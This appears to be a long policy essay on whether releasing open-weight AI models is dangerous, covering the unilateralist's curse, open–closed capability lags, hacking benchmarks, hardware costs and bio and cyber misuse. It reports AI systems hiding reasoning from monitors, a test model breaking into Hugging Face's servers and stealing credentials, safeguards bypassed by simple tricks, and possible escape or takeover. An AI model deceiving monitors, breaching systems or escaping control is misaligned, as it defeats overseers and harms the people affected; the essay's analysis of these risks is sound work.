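In their model, each person estimates the value of the project, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the project is harmful, most people will see that and hold back. But it takes only one overestimate for the project to go ahead, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. If each of n people has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, and their errors are independent, then

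chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though each developer is careful enough to be right 95% of the time. The chance is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. It is also 64% if ten developers each make two such decisions, for successive generations of models.

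The unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo a mistake, but a developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights. Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. The theory assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, but a company that also wants customers is probably more likely to judge its own model safe.

However, the curse applies only to harmful projects. When publishing a model would do good, having many developers helps, because one overcautious company can't deprive everyone of the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that people who acted alone have often done good, and cited Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession and argues that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress almost everywhere. It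 accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, although it argues that well-meaning people cause little of the trouble there. A model that could help someone make a weapon seems to fall under that exception.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

The 40% figure assumes that the ten developers make their mistakes independently, but they read the same papers and run many of the same tests. If they all relied on the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would fall to 5%. An intermediate case is more realistic. If there is a 2% chance that a flaw in the standard tests misleads all ten, and their mistakes are otherwise independent, with each developer still wrong 5% of the time overall, the chance of a release is about 28%.

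Shared mistakes reduce the danger only if each developer's own error rate stays the same, and a common blind spot can raise that rate. In mid-2024, for example, every developer relying on public methods would have missed the effects of reasoning training. If ten developers trust a shared test that misses a danger 40% of the time, a release is as likely as it was with the ten independent developers. But when the shared test fails, none of the ten will object and warn the others.

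Pooling evidence before deciding works much better, because independent errors partly cancel out. In one of the examples that Bostrom and colleagues used, the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, which gives each person a 16% chance of thinking the project good. For five people, the model implies these chances that the project goes ahead:

| How the five decide | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
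|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% |

People can also allow for the curse without talking to each other, by acting only when the project looks clearly good. With four people, the best rule in the paper's example is to act only if they estimate the project's value to be at least 1, rather than anything above zero. This cuts the chance that someone goes ahead with the harmful project from 50% to about 9%.

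These remedies work only if everyone adopts them, and the developer that most needs them is probably the least likely to. Pooling information is also difficult in AI because companies keep unreleased models secret from competitors, and a detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could help an attacker do the same.

### How small steps add up

A dangerous model can also become public without any developer making a large mistake. Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people can already download. Each release raises that baseline for the next developer and none lowers it, so small increases in risk can add up.

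If ten developers in turn publish models that are each 3% more capable than the last, the final model is about 34% more capable than the starting model (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Suppose the starting model scores 80 on a test with a capability threshold of 100. The seventh release scores 98 and the eighth scores 101. The eighth developer can truthfully report that its model adds only 3%, as each of the previous seven did. A rule that no model may score more than 10% above the original 80 would have stopped the fourth release.

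In judging gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues put more weight on marginal risk than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once the weights are public. But they cautioned that with this approach, a series of open releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any obvious leap, and they asked developers to consider absolute risk as well. They also reported margins of error several percentage points wide on some of their tests, so a tester could easily miss a 3% step.

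Recent steps in hacking ability have been much larger than 3%. ExploitBench measures how well a model can attack hardened software. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in June 2026, scored 24.4%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, scored 54.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai's score more than doubled in about two months.

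A model can score higher without bringing the worst outcome closer. TechInformed reports that the British and American government institutes that test AI models found that Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models did so in an average of 20.

The size of a step also depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 was a big advance on Kimi K3 but well behind the closed Claude Mythos 5, which scored 78.0%. A developer that compares its model with the best closed one can nearly always say that the release adds nothing new.

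Even an honestly measured baseline can be too low, because people can improve models that are already public. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. A June measurement of GLM-5.2 would have given a score of about 24%, but further training of the same base model soon more than doubled it.

### What developers do before a release

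OpenAI has published the most thorough tests, and it delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety work. But the Centre for Future Generations criticises the decision to release the model, because OpenAI compared it with a "moving target", used its own internal rules and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

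The open models in OpenAI's comparison came from those two companies and Moonshot, which hadn't reported worst-case fine-tuning either. So even though OpenAI was more careful, it measured its marginal risk against a baseline set partly by less thoroughly tested models.

Z.ai did much less for GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, or the biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes in its own assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open model themselves can get round its refusals anyway. It is more worrying that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model,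 especially as the company co-wrote Tse and colleagues' open-weight risk framework.

Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3. The model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected, and it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped with the evaluation before Z.ai released the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple tricks got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, and never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result agrees with SaferAI's finding about the previous model.

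Moonshot changed course within a few months. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Moonshot published the weights anyway. In October, according to AsiaOne, it announced that it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and that it aims to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

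### Can a pledge tied to the frontier stop the ratchet?

The answer depends on which frontier Moonshot means. "Absolute" suggests the best model of any kind, open or closed. On that reading, Moonshot could publish a model considerably better at hacking than any existing open model and still keep its word. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

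The limit also rises whenever a closed company improves its models. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 on some test, the best open model scores 82, both gain 3 points a month, and the capability threshold is 110. The closed model crosses the threshold after a little over three months and the open model after a little over nine, without the open developer ever breaking the pledge. The pledge only ensures that a closed model crosses first, which gives defenders about six months to prepare in this example. The real interval may be shrinking, since AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for more recent models.

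The best closed model can also do more than attackers can get it to do. As Henry Papadatos of SaferAI put it, "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". When the government institutes compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they tested the closed models with safeguards switched off, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. An open model that merely matched them would therefore give some attackers an ability they didn't have before.

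The pledge would be much stricter if it referred only to open models. If every open developer made and kept the same promise, the ratchet would stop. But one developer outside the agreement could raise the limit for all the others. If Z.ai published a stronger model, Moonshot could match it without breaking its promise.

A pledge not to publish anything above a fixed score would not have these problems. But it would require a developer to hold back even after its competitors had gone ahead, which may be why Moonshot tied its promise to the frontier. That promise is also only an aim, covers only hacking, and leaves Moonshot to judge its own compliance.

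### Few developers, under pressure

One reply to the unilateralist's curse is that few companies can train a leading open model. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) describes Moonshot and Z.ai as dominating the top of the field by reputation. If two developers are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance of a wrong release is just under 10%. But if each is wrong 23% of the time, the risk is about the same as with ten developers who are each wrong 5% of the time. Once a strong model is public, other groups can also develop it further without training a model from scratch, as NVIDIA did with Llama.

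Another reply is that companies value their reputations and governments can pressure them. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that institutions usually control the curse. For instance, it seems unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over everyone else's objections, because countries have long experience of negotiating such things. But Armstrong expects the curse to matter for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

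Reputation gives developers reasons both to be cautious and to release quickly. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's pledge suggest that open developers don't want to seem reckless. But they also gain attention by publishing when others hold back. Lambert thinks Z.ai rushed out GLM-5.2 on a Saturday to take advantage of complaints that Anthropic was hostile to open science, and says Chinese developers have regularly sought easy marketing wins like this.

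Governments have sent mixed signals about open-weight models. In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both open source and "security and controllability" in one speech. Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Shen had already reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that analysts were warning tighter rules might be close. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The proposal could affect open models if officials treated publishing weights as an export. In the United States, the White House's voluntary reviews cover some closed models but reportedly not open ones.

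A national government could make all the developers in its country follow one decision. That would reduce the number of independent decision-makers, perhaps to two if only China and the United States had companies at this level. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse would then apply between countries, because the most optimistic government would allow the release.

### "Somebody else would release it"

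A developer may accept all of this and still say that holding back is pointless because a rival will soon publish a similar model. Sometimes that is true. DeepSeek and Alibaba matched gpt-oss within weeks, so if OpenAI had cancelled its release, the public would have waited only a little longer for an equally capable model.

But the argument depends on a forecast of what other developers will do, which can be wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion. He at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's own bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb.

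With ten developers, one developer's decision to hold back makes a difference only if the other nine also hold back. If each of the nine independently publishes with probability r, the chance that all nine hold back is (1 − r)⁹.

| Chance that each of the others publishes | Chance that the tenth developer's restraint keeps the model from the public |
|---|---|
| 5% | 63% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 25% | 8% |
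| 50% | 0.2% |

One developer's restraint matters a great deal when the others are careful, but hardly matters when each of them is as likely as not to publish. How likely they are to publish depends partly on how many of them believe that somebody else would publish anyway. If all ten developers believe this, all ten publish, and each can point to the other nine as proof that it was right. If none of them believes it, the model may stay private. The belief can therefore be correct for each developer and still cause the model to become public.

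The delay can matter even when a rival would follow. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks unaided, only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public about five months later, Fasano and colleagues report. Small changes in timing can also add up, as small steps in capability do. If each of ten releases brings the next one forward by a month, together they bring the last one forward by ten months, although each developer can say it changed the date by only a month.

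Researchers have sometimes held back together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed the dangers. Any of them could have argued that a competitor would go ahead, but the pause held until a conference agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. Open-weight developers would find this harder, because they compete for customers and the leading ones answer to rival governments. But a developer that would prefer to hold back could offer to withhold models above a fixed level if named competitors did the same. If they accepted and kept to the agreement, the assumption that somebody else would publish anyway would be wrong. If they refused, the developer could publish as planned and would have lost very little.

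## Do open models trail too far behind closed ones to matter?

Even if some open developer always goes ahead with a release, closed models may already have shown what an AI of that ability can do. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that because closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, aligned closed models would have that long to warn people and prepare a defence. He notes that the lead has lasted for several years and expects it to continue. He also thinks defenders will still have the advantage after those six months.

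He was writing about AI takeover, but a lead also helps against misuse. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", because people defending computer networks can use the strongest closed models before attackers get open models of similar ability.

The argument holds only if the lag is long enough to use and a model that is six months behind on release day stays behind. Alexander assumes the second condition in a closing note, where he contrasts today's open models with an older fear that anyone who got hold of a leaked algorithm could become a leading developer. He writes that today's users can use an open model "but not improve upon it". That is fair if he means that few of them could train a successor from scratch, but other people have greatly improved published models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

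### How long is the lag?

Most measurements of the open–closed lag use the same basic method. Researchers test an open model, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and count the time between the two releases. The 2026 results below come from AISI, CAISI (2026), Epoch AI, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and a calculation by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

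| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | A long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Barry for Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | The best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
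| Mozilla, September | Leading open models | Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

AISI used 70 of its 96 short hacking tasks to compare new models with older ones. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require an expert with more than ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February.

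The long attack takes place on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

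Kimi K3 got further a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times in ten.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes had only this benchmark for estimating Kimi K3's overall hacking ability, and all of the benchmark's 41 tasks involve the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They also warn that their simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Even so, they concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended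 company by itself once someone had given it a way in.

### Why the figures differ

The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by half a year. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with closed models about two months older. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, some of them unpublished, and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (90% to 91%) but trailed it on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language (44% to 60%).

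CAISI combined its tests with a method that psychologists use to compare students who have taken different exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The method then finds the values that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times the odds. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which makes its estimate of an eight-month gap more believable than DeepSeek's estimate of two months. DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests on which its model did well, and a developer may also have trained a model on questions similar to those in public tests.

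An open model can lag behind closed ones by different amounts in different subjects. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The argument about dangerous releases depends on the lag in the dangerous subject, which a general average may overstate or understate.

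The measured lag also depends on the date the count ends. Raschka's figure of 93 days runs to 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open model had appeared. Raschka found lags at release of 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's open model Ergo, which came out on 1 December. A developer deciding whether to publish needs the lag at release, since that is when the weights become public.

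The gap in benchmark points is a poor guide to how many months open models trail closed ones. Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as its American rivals on ExploitBench, but closed models may have gained most of that lead in a single jump. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest advances in hacking it had ever recorded. A large gap can also shrink a lot within two months. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%.

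Nobody can say with confidence whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shorter than in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports that the average lag in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging all models by one fixed set of tests, because each test is "a product of a particular era". Once most models score close to 100% on an old test, it can't show that the best of them have moved further ahead.

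Mozilla observes that the gap between open and closed models opens again with each new round of closed releases, so extrapolating from its estimated growth rates is a poor way to forecast when open models will catch up. It estimated that the length of task a closed model can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. It also estimated that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

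All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full lead is probably longer. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not make a special effort to get their best performance. Alexander's six months is a reasonable estimate for hacking, though perhaps a little generous for general ability.

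A model months behind the best can still do serious damage. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The best closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.3, but their lead didn't protect users whose browsers hadn't yet received the fixes.

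### When would the dangerous release happen?

A short derivation, using invented numbers, illustrates when the lag gives enough warning.

Suppose closed models reach some critical level of ability at time T, and open models lag by L months. An open model published at time t is then as capable as the best closed model was at t − L. After its release, people improve it with new methods, which in the end add as much as g months of progress by closed models would have done. The published weights can therefore eventually match the closed models of time t − L + g. They can become dangerous if this is no earlier than T, so the first release that matters comes at

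t = T + L − g.

If nobody could improve a published model, as in Alexander's picture, g would be zero and the release would come L months after closed models had shown the danger. With L = 6 and g = 9, the release comes at T + 6 − 9, three months before any closed model reaches the critical level. At release, the open model would match a closed model from nine months before T, and nobody would yet have seen the dangerous ability in any model.

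Other assumptions give these dates for the first release that matters:

| Lag (L) | Later methods add 2 months | Later methods add 6 months | Later methods add 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month after T | 3 months before T | 6 months before T |
| 6 months | 4 months after T | At T | 3 months before T |
| 8 months | 6 months after T | 2 months after T | 1 month before T |

The answer depends on whether the lag between open and closed models exceeds the gain from later methods, so measuring the lag isn't enough. That gain is much harder to measure, as the varied results of retraining Llama showed.

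Even a positive answer may not be enough, because people need time to react. If L is 6 and g is 2, developers have four months after the first warning to stop publishing. If they take five months to recognise the danger and agree on what to do, they will be a month late. The record so far isn't encouraging, since GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by about five months and Z.ai held its weights back for only two weeks. Developers would have to react much faster than that, though a danger worse than hacking might speed them up.

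### Who meets the danger first?

Closed developers will usually see a dangerous new ability first, even if open weights released three months before T could later acquire it. Closed developers can use new methods too, and they start with stronger models.

Suppose again that L is 6 and g is 9, and that new methods improve published weights by half a month's worth of progress every month, up to the full nine months' worth. At time T a closed developer discovers the danger and warns everyone, and every open developer stops publishing that day. The best public model is then six months of progress short of the critical level. At half a month's progress per month, it reaches that level a year later, even though nobody has released new weights since the warning.

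In one respect this example favors Alexander's case more than his own does, because defenders would have 12 months to prepare instead of six. They could repair software, tighten controls on dangerous materials and use the closed models to look for weaknesses. But they would be preparing for a model that was certain to become dangerous, because it had been released before anyone knew of a reason to keep it private. The danger would appear first in closed models, but the open release would already have made it unavoidable.

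A sudden advance would give defenders less warning than slow improvement does. If one new method supplied all nine months' worth of progress at once, the public weights would become dangerous as soon as the method was public, so defenders would have warning only for as long as its inventors kept it secret. For reasoning training, that was about four months, from the release of OpenAI's o1 to the release of DeepSeek-R1. If a university group had discovered the method and published it immediately, closed and open models could have improved at almost the same time.

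### Llama 3.1 and the warning that came second

Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough check of the formula against real dates, though for a harmless ability. By Raschka's measure, it was 71 days behind closed models when Meta published it in late July 2024, so it matched their level in mid-May. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, so closed models had reached its level around mid-September 2024.

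Hermes 4, the retrained Llama, nearly matched the original R1 on GPQA Diamond (70.6% against 71.5%). On that test, later methods raised the old Llama weights from a level that closed models had reached in May 2024 to one they reached that September. That makes g about four months, while L was a little over two. The formula therefore puts the release about seven weeks before the first closed model at the higher level, which matches the actual dates of late July and mid-September.

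The comparison mixes a broad index with a single science test, and the retraining hardly improved Llama's factual knowledge, so g would be smaller for abilities that depend on knowing more. Hermes 4 also didn't appear until 2025, when closed models had been publicly known to reason at that level for most of a year. People therefore had plenty of warning before the old weights caught up, but it came after Meta had published them.

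A four-month gain from later methods was enough for this to happen because Llama was so close to the closed models at release. If Llama had lagged by eight months, the same gain would have left Meta four months to see the new ability and reconsider. The open developers closest to the frontier therefore have the least time to learn from closed models, and their models are also the ones people most want to improve.

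### What if closed developers hold back?

The argument so far depends on closed developers continuing to advance and on outsiders finding out what their models can do. Mills (2026) gave reasons to doubt both in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think researchers can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

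These two choices would affect the warning differently. Suppose closed models would reach the critical level in month 12, open models are six months behind, and closed developers stop advancing in month 4. If open developers continue at their previous pace, they match the stalled closed models in month 10 and reach the critical level in month 18. They would have reached it then anyway, but no closed model has reached it first, so the six months of warning are lost. If later methods add nine months' worth of progress, the release that matters comes in month 9, a month before open models catch up with the stalled closed ones.

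Open developers might slow down during a pause, however, because they learn from closed models through distillation, published methods and seeing what is possible. If the pause halved their speed from month 4, they would reach the critical level in month 32 instead of month 18. The world would lose its warning from closed models but gain 14 months, which could be a very good trade if people used the time well. Nobody has measured how much open progress depends on closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. A model trained partly on closed models' answers would learn little about hacking from models that refuse to discuss it.

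If closed developers keep training models but don't release them, they can still discover the danger in month 12. Others benefit only if the developers share their findings or let some outsiders use the model. Anthropic handled this fairly well when it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Keeping models private would also distort published measurements of the gap. Open models would appear to catch up with the best closed models on sale, even if they were still just as far behind the private ones.

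Alexander was counting on aligned closed models, but Mills's sources described internal models that are difficult or impossible to control in tests. These models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account of it. Developers could still learn from such a model that a dangerous ability exists, but they would be unwise to rely on its plan for dealing with the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model that escaped from its developer could cause a disaster before any open model became capable of causing one.

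Delays to closed models have not held up open releases. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 came out with its weights in June 2026, while the US government was still discussing how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Preserving the warning is not a good reason for closed developers to race ahead. If they reach the critical level three months sooner and the open–closed lag stays at six months, an open model at that level is also released three months sooner. Speeding up helps only if it lengthens the lag, and it leaves everyone less time to learn how to control the closed models.

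A pause might directly restrain one open developer, Moonshot, because it tied its pledge on hacking to the absolute frontier. If closed models stopped improving, that limit would stop rising, and Moonshot would have to hold back its next model once it caught up, provided it kept its word. Z.ai has made no such promise, so the pause would give it an opportunity to take the lead.

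## Would a dangerous model in public hands be beyond recovery?

Suppose a dangerous model becomes public because its developer recognised the danger too late. The release would cause a catastrophe beyond recovery only if someone attempted the dangerous use, had enough hardware to run the model, succeeded before defenders responded, and did damage too great to repair.

Once a model's weights are permanently public, people have unlimited time to try to misuse it. If there is a 1% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe every year, the chance is about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty. If the yearly chance starts at 1% but defenders halve it every year, the chance of a catastrophe over all future years is just under 2%. The weights stay public forever in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than the weights become more dangerous. That comparison looks different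 for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

### What it takes to run a large model

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored at 4 bits each and the rest more precisely. The published files take up about 1,560 gigabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda. That is nearly 200 times what an 8-gigabyte gaming card can hold.

A server with eight of AMD's 288-gigabyte chips has more than enough memory to hold the model. Lambda used 16 chips in its tests, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide lists set-ups with 16 or 32. Moonshot recommends at least 64, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). A company needs the larger set-ups to answer many customers quickly, but an attacker can make do with one slow copy.

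Nobody has to buy these machines. In *Kimi K3*, a chip-rental company suggests renting an eight-chip server instead. At an illustrative $5 per chip-hour, the costs would be:

| Set-up | Chips | Cost per hour | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | $40 | $28,800 |
| Lambda's tests | 16 | $80 | $57,600 |
| Moonshot's recommendation | 64 | $320 | $230,400 |

A week on one server would cost $6,720, which a criminal group and many individuals could afford. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes using an old server with plenty of ordinary memory instead of a cluster that costs more than $100,000. This might work because the model uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token.

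So hardware is a weak obstacle for someone who wants advice or help with a single attack. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. A commenter on LessWrong made the same point about weapons, arguing that giving clear instructions and a little help with laboratory errors takes a trivial amount of computing.

Hardware is a much bigger obstacle for an AI that tries to overpower everyone else. Ten thousand servers of the size in the first row would contain 80,000 chips and cost about $3.5 billion a year to rent. Few data centres have that many chips, and their owners could switch them off.

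### Cyberattacks

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one happens. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI system broke into the company's servers. He concludes that campaigners should use their influence to prevent a danger only if acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

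He thinks hacking with open models fails that test. He expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage, victims to sue some technology companies, and governments to then panic and ban open weights, long before the internet collapses. He also says defenders with open models might prevent the damage, which would make a ban unnecessary.

A ban would stop only new releases, so recovery would depend on repairing software and computers faster than attackers can break into them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes one such repair. The attackers' system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

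The political reaction was less dramatic than Alexander's theory suggests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 11 days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and the following month Z.ai launched a model that was much better at hacking. This is weak evidence against him, because the damage was small and the attacker was not using an open model. Willison recounts that OpenAI's own models carried out the attack during a test. But a disaster may have to be considerably larger than this one before governments act.

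A cyberattack could be unrecoverable if it disabled electricity and communications in many countries at once, since people need both to repair anything else. Alexander's argument can hold even if such an attack is possible, but only if many lesser attacks come first. That seems likely, because criminals attack constantly and have no reason to wait for a perfect weapon.

### Biological attacks

Alexander makes a similar argument about bioterrorism, though with less confidence. Bioterrorists have mostly been ineffective. The median attack by individuals and groups on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and the list leaves out people the police caught beforehand. Familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin don't spread from person to person. He argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so an anthrax campaign that would have killed one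 person will kill two, and governments will act.

His own counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two levels. A simple model shows how much this matters. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attempts happen at random, at an average rate of r per year, then

chance of at least one attempt in t years = 1 − e^(−rt).

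Defenders also need time to act on the warning. If a defence takes D years to build and the nine doublings take w years, a useful warning has to come within the first w − D years. With one attempt a year, the chances are:

| AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness | Nine doublings take | Any warning | Warning at least 1 year ahead | Warning at least 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 4.5 years | 99% | 97% | 92% |
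| Every 4 months | 3 years | 95% | 86% | 63% |
| Every 2 months | 1.5 years | 78% | 39% | 0% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. With two attempts a year, the first chance in the bottom row rises from 78% to 95% and the second from 39% to 63%. The last stays at zero, because even an attack on the first day would leave too little time for a defence that takes two years.

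Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that defence will take at least that long. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he worries that capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compares the defence effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID vaccines. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within about a year of the virus's discovery, but making and distributing enough for the world took much longer.

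Amodei presents this as a worry to test before release, and he does not measure how far ahead attackers would be. If he is right about the materials, stricter controls on suppliers would also help less than Alexander's argument requires, and a ban on new open models would help even less.

There is some evidence that AI already helps beginners. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan of those who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. People with a workable plan must still do the laboratory work, but the report found that AI was also good at helping people solve problems in the lab.

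Unskilled attackers may gain the most. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes Amodei's view that most individual attackers are disturbed and behave unpredictably. This unpredictability makes it hard to say whether AI would bring more small failures first, as Alexander hopes, or let someone who would otherwise have failed succeed on the first attempt.

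Alexander's fallback argument is that hacking alone will get people's attention, even if nobody attempts a biological attack. It might, but people may respond only to the risk of hacking. Moonshot's removal of dangerous training data covers hacking but not biology. An attack also serves as a warning only if people know AI was involved, and investigators might treat the first AI-assisted attack as an ordinary one if the attacker ran an open model on a private machine.

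### Loss of control outside the laboratories

Alexander accepts that small disasters may give no warning of an AI takeover. He compares a superintelligent AI to the Japanese planners of the Pearl Harbor attack, who hid their intentions until they were ready. He worries less about open models in this scenario because he expects closed models to reach superintelligence first.

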